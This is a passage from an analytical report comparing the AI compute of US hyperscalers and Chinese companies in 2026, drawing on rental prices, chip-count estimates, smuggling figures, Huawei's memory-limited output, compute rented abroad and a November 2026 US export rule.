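| Foreign share of Chinese chip money | None to 30% | 10.6–12.3 | 1.16 |
| Number of US companies | Four to six | 10.4–11.1 | 1.08 |

A 10% error in total spending matters about as much as a 10% error in compute per dollar, so the ranking mostly reflects how uncertain outsiders are about each input. ByteDance's budget comes first because the two reported figures for it differ by $40 billion.

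The start-of-2026 row uses January prices for the 950PR and 910C. The 950DT was not yet on sale, so the row uses Epoch AI's figure of $20,000. The construction row ranges from almost no saving per megawatt to the unadjusted saving of 56%. Even across that range, construction costs affect the result less than the price of Huawei's chips does.

The B300's price is also an estimate. UOB Private Bank's *Compute is revenue* puts the selling price of the slightly older B200 at about $35,000. Using that price and the B200's roughly 2.5 H100e per chip would raise US compute per dollar by 13% and the central ratio to 12.6.

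### Common errors

A 950DT costs $20,000, half as much as a B300, so adjusting China's spending to US prices means doubling its $66 billion chip budget. This raises China's total from $150 billion to $216 billion and cuts the spending ratio to 3.6. Doubling the whole $150 billion would give $300 billion and a ratio of 2.6, but that would wrongly apply the chip discount to land, buildings and ordinary servers. Neither ratio measures compute, because neither accounts for chip speed.

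A second possible mistake is to correct for speed twice. The 2.5 in the upper bound already combines a fivefold difference in speed with a twofold difference in price. An analyst who multiplies by 2.5 and then by 5 to account for Huawei's slower chips gets 65 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. Similarly, ChinaTalk's "usable compute" figures already include a limit set by memory bandwidth, so applying a full utilisation discount to them would double-count the time chips spend waiting for memory.

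Mixing number formats can also produce a very large gap. Dividing the B300's 4-bit speed (13.5 PFLOPS) by the 950DT's 8-bit speed (1 PFLOPS) makes the Nvidia chip look 13.5 times as fast. After adjusting for price, the compute ratio would be about 35.

A consistent 4-bit comparison is legitimate, but it widens the gap. B300s provide 3.8 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar as Huawei's 2026 mix, compared with 2.0 times when measured in H100e, partly because the 910C runs no faster at 4 bits than at 16. If the gap for the other chips widened in the same proportion, the central ratio would be about 21.

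Counting prepayments as installed chips overstates China's compute. Tencent prepaid about $20 billion for computing power in the second and third quarters. Treating all of it as chips installed this year would add 540,000 H100e to the Chinese total and cut the central ratio from 11.1 to about 8.5. If the money mostly pays for rented machines, part of it covers their electricity and buildings rather than chips.

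### What an hour of compute rents for

Rental prices offer a rough check on the calculation. An hour of comparable compute costs no more than twice as much in China as in the US, although one might expect a larger gap if Chinese companies get less than half as much compute per dollar.

The best Chinese figure comes from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that publishes commodity prices. Its index converts the rents of several chips into the hourly price of one H100-equivalent. The index stood at 16.535 yuan on 20 November, or $2.47 at 6.70 yuan to the dollar, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). That price includes value-added tax (SMM, 2026). Without the tax, at China's standard rate of 13%, it would be about $2.18.

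For US rents, 赵's *AI需求分化* cites a JPMorgan report based on a Bloomberg index of prices at cloud companies other than the hyperscalers. In September, an H100 rented for $2.64 an hour and a B200 for $5.70. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so its rent was $2.28 an hour per H100e. Chinese and US rents are therefore close, which, taken literally, would put the compute ratio near the lower bound of 5.

The rental price depends heavily on the measure used, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month. The table adds other prices, including on-demand rates at the cloud company Nebius from TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* and two Chinese quotes from SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. The Chinese quotes are monthly rents for eight-chip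 servers, which are divided by eight and then by 730 hours to get an hourly price per chip.

| Chip and type of price | Date (2026) | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, H100, one-year lease | August | $1.94 | $1.94 |
| China, H200, monthly quote | August | $3.58 | $3.58 |
| China, SMM index | November | – | $2.47 |
| Bloomberg index, H100 | September | $2.64 | $2.64 |
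| Bloomberg index, B200 | September | $5.70 | $2.28 |
| Nebius on demand, H100 | October | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Nebius on demand, H200 | October | $5.40 | $5.40 |
| Nebius on demand, B300 | October | $9.50 | $3.75 |

A fair comparison needs similar contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March, up from $1.70 the previous October. The Chinese one-year quote in August was lower than the March price. Newer chips cost much more on some measures. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, or about $4.29 an hour per H100e.

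### Why rents are a poor guide to the compute gap

Rents depend on what customers will pay for existing machines, while the calculation above depends on what new machines cost. The SMM index covers the H100, A100, H20, Ascend 910B and RTX 4090. Hyperscalers are mainly buying other chips in 2026, and many owners of the indexed chips paid much less for them than a replacement would cost now.

US rents also include a large premium for scarcity. At UOB's prices, a B200 rented out around the clock earns back its purchase price in 8.8 months, and an H100 in 19.4. Those figures leave out the rest of the server, power and financing, but they suggest a B200's rent is far above its cost. A hyperscaler that buys its own chips doesn't pay that premium. In China, an H200 bought at the university's price and rented out at SMM's quote would take about 25 months. Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026) gives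 a similar payback of about two years for investors who finance rented hardware. So owners' costs can differ greatly even when rents are similar.

Rental quotes also don't track rated compute. The H100 and H200 have the same rated compute, but the H200 rented for 84% more than the H100 in China and only 20% more at Nebius. The Chinese quotes may involve different lease terms, but customers are paying for memory and availability as well as rated speed.

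Buyers may not be able to get chips at the quoted price. When two buyers each sought 128 H100 units this summer, suppliers replied that nobody in the market could provide them, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity*. Operators were offering 65,000–68,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, more than 10,000 yuan below the market price. Huxiu reports that Chinese demand for AI compute grew 417% in a year while supply grew 128%, and that customers must sign one- to three-year contracts to get high-end chips.

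In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication says China has both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Machines sit unused outside peak hours, training needs large clusters while inference needs small ones, and regions with cheap power lack customers. Unwanted machines can lower the average rent even when large clusters are unavailable.

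GPU rents in China were also low in 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* reported that eight A100s cost about $6 an hour there, 40% less than in the US, even though export controls already covered the chip. A small customer could rent a server at that price, but a hyperscaler could not have used it to estimate how much compute a billion dollars of new chips would provide.

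## Check the result against counts of chips

Counting chips gives a wider gap than the 11 to 1 ratio from the spending figures. Chinese factories, licensed imports and smuggling will together supply China with roughly 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e in 2026. Even if Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu bought all of it, the largest US companies would be adding 10 to 17 times as much compute. If the four bought two-thirds of it, the US companies would be adding 15 to 26 times as much.

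Counting chips avoids the two weakest inputs in the spending calculation, ByteDance's budget and the share of Chinese capex that goes to AI chips. But a count also has weak inputs, especially the volume of smuggled chips.

### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

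**71% ÷ 5% = 14**

Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million. "Just over 5%" of that is around 1.1 million H100e, so the ratio is nearer 13 before rounding.

This ratio compares five companies with a whole country. The Chinese share includes chips at telecom operators, state-backed computing centres and Huawei itself, so a comparison of hyperscalers alone would give a higher figure. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds about as much compute as Epoch AI attributed to all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger data centre, which has 81,000 H100e, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies nearly 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2.

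### How Epoch AI builds the shares

Most of the work is dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21% of data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta 11%. It then compares the result with each company's capex. Meta's capex grew so fast in 2025 that, at a constant 11%, Nvidia equipment would have made up a shrinking part of it, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

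Hyperscalers also pay 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so the same revenue represents more chips. If buyers with half the market get a 10% discount, the correction is:

**(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 1.06**

Epoch AI assigns all of Google's and Amazon's custom chips made through 2025 to those companies. Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1–4.5 million.

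For China, Epoch AI adds up the Nvidia and AMD chips designed for the Chinese market, 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the export controls, and every Ascend chip, assuming that Huawei sold all it made. The official Nvidia sales come to about 400,000 H100e. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated compute.

The US half of the count isn't fully independent of dollar figures, because it relies on Nvidia's revenue, average chip prices and, for some companies, capex. If Epoch AI had the B300's price wrong, both the count and the spending calculation would be off in the same direction. The Chinese half relies more on analysts' estimates of how many chips Huawei shipped.

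Customs records are a more independent check, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about 7 to 1 counts chips by location rather than by owner, so the US share leaves out US hyperscalers' data centres in other countries.

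China's share by number of chips is much higher, at about 18%, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The two shares show how weak the average chip in China is compared with the average chip elsewhere:

**(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51**

Counting chips would therefore make China's share look almost twice as large. The US share is still rising and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

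### What the ownership count leaves out

The 5% excludes smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so Oracle machines rented by a Chinese customer count as US compute.

Smuggling matters most for compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips came from the hyperscalers' purchases, so adding them to China's total leaves the US total at 14.2 million.

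| What the Chinese total includes | China (million H100e) | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ownership count | 1.1 | 13 |
| Plus smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.4 | 10 |
| Plus smuggled chips, median | 1.8 | 8 |
| Plus smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.7 | 5 |
| Plus smuggled chips (median) and smaller Chinese makers | 2.0 | 7 |

The last row uses ChinaTalk's figures for nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip business with 70,500 H100e and Cambricon with about 44,000. The nine together add about 204,000 H100e, less than a third of the median for smuggling.

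The range for smuggled chips is wide because nobody knows what fraction of the trade has been detected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the total. It made one estimate from chips that went missing outside China (a median of 530,000 H100e) and another from the resale market inside China (700,000), then combined them.

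ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000. Epoch AI counts 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more compute, because it assumes a larger share were from Nvidia's newest generation. The two estimates overlap substantially, but both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest alleged smuggling case, $2.5 billion of hardware amounted to about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would be about 180,000 H100e from Malaysia alone, which is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand.

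### ChinaTalk's two estimates

ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to Chinese users, by different analysts who compared their results only after finishing. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's supply estimate has four parts.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
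| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote compute | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without remote compute, the total is 1.8 million, close to the 2.0 million in the last row of the earlier table. The match is only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips largely from Epoch AI, and those make up 1.16 million of the 1.8 million.

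ChinaTalk's full 2.8 million includes some machines that US companies own and Chinese customers use remotely. Dividing the US hyperscalers' 14.2 million by that figure, for a ratio of 5, would be a mistake because it would count the same chips on both sides.

The second ChinaTalk estimate starts from workloads. It adds up the compute needed for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and arrives at 237,000 H100e running continuously. It then converts this into a stock of chips:

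**237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 (chips deployed for inference)**

**431,000 + 128,000 for training = 559,000**

**559,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million**

The 55% is the assumed share of deployed inference capacity in use at any moment. The 20% is the assumed share of all chips China has ever bought that are active, since many are in transit, being installed or waiting between training runs. The 128,000 comes from an estimated 298 million H100e-hours of training a year, on clusters that each run for about four months.

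The total depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk's analyst chose 20% based on conversations and commonly quoted ranges, and admits that several of the workload figures are guesses.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 431,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests, yet the final step divides it by the share of chips that are active. Spread over a whole year, the training hours equal about 34,000 H100e running continuously. Adding that to the 237,000 and dividing once gives a much smaller fleet:

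**(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = 1.4 million**

The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because the range from workloads (1.9–5.6 million H100e) is so wide that it would have overlapped with almost any plausible count of chips. The workload estimate does make a very large hidden stock somewhat less likely, since tens of millions of H100e would have to be idle or doing work that ChinaTalk missed.

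### Why official Chinese figures look larger

Chinese officials report computing capacity in exaflops, each equal to a million trillion operations a second. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply estimate pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025.

The total depends on the number format. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and gives its format as 16-bit. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if the later figure uses the same format:

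**1,590,000,000 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 1.6 million H100e**

That is less than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. If the official figure were for 8-bit operations, it would equal only 800,000 H100e. The official figure looks enormous mainly because exaflops are an unfamiliar unit.

The growth is harder to explain. Going from 788 to 1,590 exaflops in six months would mean adding about 810,000 H100e. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in all of 2025. If every one had been a 910C, they would equal at most 610,000 H100e. Tao reports that the research firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. Officials may have widened what they count, included consumer graphics cards or used more generous chip ratings.

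Shares of global "computing capacity" have a different problem, because the term is broader than AI compute and probably includes ordinary servers, of which China has many. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September that China had 21% of the total and the US 46%. Those figures put the US only 2.2 times ahead.

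Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e equals about 19,800 exaflops at 16 bits. China's official total of 1,590 exaflops would be 8% of that. Even with the official total, then, China's share is much closer to Epoch AI's figure than to Wu's. An analyst should check what the total for the rest of the world includes before using any published share.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e.

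**23 million ÷ 0.88 million = 26**

Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range. This ratio compares two chipmakers and can't be read as a ratio of hyperscalers' compute, because Nvidia sells worldwide and the US companies also have their own chips. Google's TPU shipments came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

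The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip production, because Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. They stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US export controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. The next table shows where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from, with the compute calculated from each chip's rated speed.

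| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about 14% of the compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM speculative, but the largest part of the total doesn't depend on that estimate.

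Processors seem to be a looser limit. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that very large-scale Ascend production would need at most 20,000. But Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* lists factory capacity as a serious bottleneck alongside HBM, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists both memory and the machines that print circuits onto silicon as bottlenecks. Low yields would explain some of this disagreement, because SMIC can process plenty of wafers and still get few good chips.

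Forecasts of Huawei's output differ too. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast of more than a million chips in 2026 from Huawei and Cambricon combined, while Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million for Huawei alone. James reports that Cambricon's goal is 500,000. The Cambricon chips in ChinaTalk's count average about 0.26 H100e each, and at that average 500,000 chips would add 130,000 H100e.

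The think tank CFR gave a much lower estimate, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. For that to hold, Huawei's output would have to be under 0.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI gets a figure that low only when it limits its count to chips that use Chinese HBM.

### The forecast to 2028

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, when Nvidia's output could be nearly 100 million. That would be roughly eight times Huawei's output with Chinese HBM this year, which is about 120,000 H100e. Huawei's total of 880,000 for this year isn't comparable with the 2028 forecast, because it also includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and chips that use no HBM.

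Epoch AI breaks the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte:

**2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200**

**2028: 11 × 9 = about 100**

Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly on volume. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the largest, to raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory, which cancels much of the gain. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

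Smuggled memory would help Huawei but couldn't close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### What H200 imports added

H200s have added very little to the Chinese hyperscalers' compute so far. Several large Chinese internet companies reportedly received roughly 10,000 each. If all four hyperscalers did, they added about 40,000 H100e between them, equal to about 5% of Huawei's output for the year.

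About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Together they have two-thirds as much rated compute as all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026, and each has much more memory bandwidth than most Ascends. CFR estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, and the Hong Kong stock is a fifth of that number. A count for 2026 should leave these chips out unless they enter mainland China, and a forecast for 2027 should show the total with and without them.

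### Reconciling the counts with the spending

The two methods agree well for the US. The spending calculation gave 19.8 million H100e for six companies in 2026. Counting the same purchases requires two assumptions. The first is that the five hyperscalers take 53% of Nvidia's output, the share Epoch AI used for the last quarter of 2025. The second is that Google's TPU shipments are 1 million H100e in each of the first two quarters and 2 million in each of the last two, since shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI expects 10–20% of the year's TPUs to go to Anthropic, which is buying its own.

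**Nvidia: 23 million × 0.53 = 12.2 million**

**Google TPUs: 6 million × 0.85 = 5.1 million**

That makes 17.3 million before adding Amazon's Trainium, AMD's chips and CoreWeave's purchases, which would bring the total close to 19.8 million.

The Chinese figures match much less closely. The spending calculation gave 1.78 million H100e for the four hyperscalers, while the table counts the supply available to every customer in mainland China.

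| Source in 2026 | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 220,000 | 530,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 480,000 |
| Total | 1.14 million | 1.93 million |

The low figure for the other Chinese makers assumes, as Epoch AI does, that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI compute. The high figure uses the earlier revenue forecasts, which give Huawei 57% of sales. The high figure for smuggled chips repeats Epoch AI's median for 2025 because there is no good estimate for 2026. Recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling.

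To own 1.78 million H100e of new chips, the four companies would have needed to buy nearly everything in the high case. They can't have done so, because Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, and telecom operators, state-backed centres and smaller AI companies buy them too. Against the US total of 19.8 million, the supply gives these ratios:

| Share of supply bought by the four hyperscalers | High supply | Low supply |
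|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 17 |
| Two-thirds (illustrative) | 15 | 26 |

The estimated cost of an actual site, Horinger, provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that its 81,000 H100e cost $6.4 billion, including buildings, or $79,000 per H100e. The earlier calculation assumed that 40% of capex goes to AI chips, so if chips and servers are two-thirds of the cost of a finished AI site, about 60% of capex goes to such sites. At Horinger's cost per H100e, 60% of $150 billion buys about 1.14 million H100e, which gives a ratio of 17. This estimate is also well below 1.78 million, although Horinger's cost is itself modelled.

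The gap in total compute is growing as a result. With smuggled chips and chips from smaller makers included, the US hyperscalers had about 7 times as much compute as all of mainland China at the end of 2025. Adding the 2026 figures to both sides raises the ratio to between 9 and 11.

### Short of money or short of chips?

At September prices, Huawei's entire 2026 output would cost about $28 billion, and the other Chinese makers' would cost $9–21 billion. The spending calculation gave the four hyperscalers a chip budget of $66 billion, so they could have bought every Chinese AI chip made this year and had $16–29 billion left.

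So supply limits the number of chips inside mainland China more than spending does. The 40% chip share assumed in the spending calculation is probably too high. If the four companies bought two-thirds of domestic output, they spent $25–33 billion on it, or 16–22% of their capex. The rest would have gone to foreign chips, ordinary servers, buildings and equipment abroad, or to paying more than the quoted prices.

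Chinese AI firms do face financial pressure. The six leading ones earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, and Tencent and Baidu are already spending more cash than they bring in. But the four hyperscalers have still budgeted for more chips than Chinese factories can supply. The leftover budget could roughly cover the H200s in Hong Kong, which would cost $24 billion at $40,000 each, but the buyers need Beijing's permission to import them.

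If the supply of chips is fixed, a bigger Chinese budget lowers the ratio of US to Chinese spending but not the ratio of compute. Suppose ByteDance spends $70 billion this year instead of 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). The compute ratio estimated from spending would fall from 16.5 to about 12. But with fixed supply, ByteDance would either take chips from other Chinese buyers or push up the price for everyone, and the total number of chips in China would stay the same. Huawei's price increases this year are consistent with buyers competing for a limited number of chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also describes a widening gap between demand for compute and supply in China.

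An analyst who uses the formula should therefore cap the Chinese result at the number of chips available. Otherwise, raising the capex figure while holding the chip price constant will give a count that includes chips that don't exist. The cap applies only to machines in mainland China, because Chinese companies can also spend on compute abroad.

US buyers face shortages too. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the American build-out, so some of the growth in US capex also goes to higher prices. But US buyers have more new supply coming than Chinese buyers do, because world sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, mostly from factories that Chinese companies can't use.

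More money can expand China's supply by paying for memory and chip factories, but that takes years. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e a year in an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

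## Account for compute that Chinese firms use abroad

Chinese companies use roughly 1 million H100e in data centres outside China, equal to about half of the AI compute inside the country. Counting this remote compute lowers the US-to-China ratio at the end of 2025 from about 7 to between 4 and 5. The estimate is very uncertain, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could end Chinese companies' access to much of this capacity.

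### Why capex and chip counts miss it

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, nearly as much as the four Chinese hyperscalers together gained from licensed H200s. None of it appears on the Chinese side of the comparisons so far. The cloud company records the chips as capex, while Tencent's rent is normally an operating expense, so the spending ratio stays at about 5 however much compute Chinese companies rent.

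Chinese companies rent compute abroad partly because US export rules restrict them from buying advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company can build a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but an exporter needs a licence to sell it B200s to put inside.

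Renting the same chips was legal. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that US export controls did not cover computing power supplied over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models. The Carnegie Endowment puts US hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Chinese customers have reserved much of this capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

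### How much there is

ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly picks a value for each source of compute from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs are:

- **Dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia.** The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region.
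- **Sites with confirmed chip counts**, such as those of the Chinese company INF Tech, which get a much narrower range.
- **Data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia**, with ranges based on tender documents and other reports.
- **A multiplier for access that nobody has discovered.**

The multiplier is the hardest input to defend because there is little evidence to base it on. ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

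*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported or companies have disclosed. The upper bound is all AI chips sold minus those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
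| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove compute that US frontier AI labs use | 11 million |
| Sort through the smaller buyers | 9 million |

The upper bound is so high because it includes all the compute available to rent. It would be correct only if Chinese companies rented all of it and other customers rented none. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads is also evidence against the upper bound, because even its most generous assumption about idle chips gave a total of 5.6 million H100e, including the chips in China.

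ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound. ChinaTalk's figure should be higher, since King counts only known rentals and ChinaTalk adds an allowance for unknown ones. The two estimates are not independent, though, because both rely on public reports, probably about many of the same projects.

### Adding it without counting it twice

When a US hyperscaler owns the chips that a Chinese company rents, those chips are already in the US total. Suppose Oracle owns a cluster of 100,000 H100e in Malaysia and ByteDance rents all of it. An analyst who adds the cluster to China's total must also subtract it from Oracle's. If a Japanese or Malaysian company owns the cluster, the analyst doesn't need to subtract anything, because the US hyperscalers' total doesn't include it.

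**compute ratio = (US hyperscalers' chips − those that Chinese companies use) ÷ (chips in China + chips abroad that Chinese companies use)**

Nobody has published the share of remote compute that US hyperscalers own, so the table shows both extremes. It starts from the 14.2 million H100e that the five US hyperscalers held at the end of 2025 and the 2.0 million in mainland China, including smuggled chips.

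| Remote compute (million H100e) | Chinese total (million H100e) | Ratio if US hyperscalers own none of it | Ratio if they own all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.60 (ChinaTalk, low) | 2.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.67 (King, lower bound) | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 1.03 (ChinaTalk, median) | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.80 (ChinaTalk, high) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

Skipping the subtraction changes the ratio by less than 10% at the median, because 1.03 million H100e is only 7% of what the US hyperscalers own. Leaving out remote compute altogether causes a much bigger error.

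Remote compute raises China's total by a percentage that depends on the starting point. King writes that it could be boosting Chinese compute by more than 60%, which is consistent with adding 670,000 H100e to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's ownership count. If the starting point includes smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers, the same 670,000 H100e is a 34% increase.

These ratios compare the chips that US hyperscalers own with the chips that all Chinese companies use. A comparison based only on use would also subtract the chips that the hyperscalers rent to customers in Europe and elsewhere, and add the chips that the hyperscalers rent from specialist cloud companies. The figures needed for that don't exist.

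### The ratio at the end of 2026

Without remote compute, the ratio at the end of 2026 is between 9 and 11. We don't yet have an estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies added abroad during the year, but two assumptions give a rough range. If remote compute stayed at 1.03 million H100e, the ratio is about 7 to 8. If it grew about 2.4-fold, as the US companies' own stock did, it reached almost 2.5 million H100e and the ratio is about 5 to 6.

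Tencent's prepayments suggest that it did grow. The Japanese deal works out at $80,000 a chip, or $32,000 per H100e:

**$20 billion ÷ $32,000 = 625,000 H100e**

Tencent prepaid $20 billion in the second and third quarters. If half of that was for machines abroad on similar terms, Tencent secured more than 300,000 H100e. It may have secured less, because rents have risen since the Japanese deal, and some of the capacity may not be running yet.

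### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has two parts that affect remote compute.

The first covers data centres that serve Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. BIS will review applications case by case.

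"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s**

The threshold is roughly four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times that size, so the rule should cover any cluster big enough to train a leading model.

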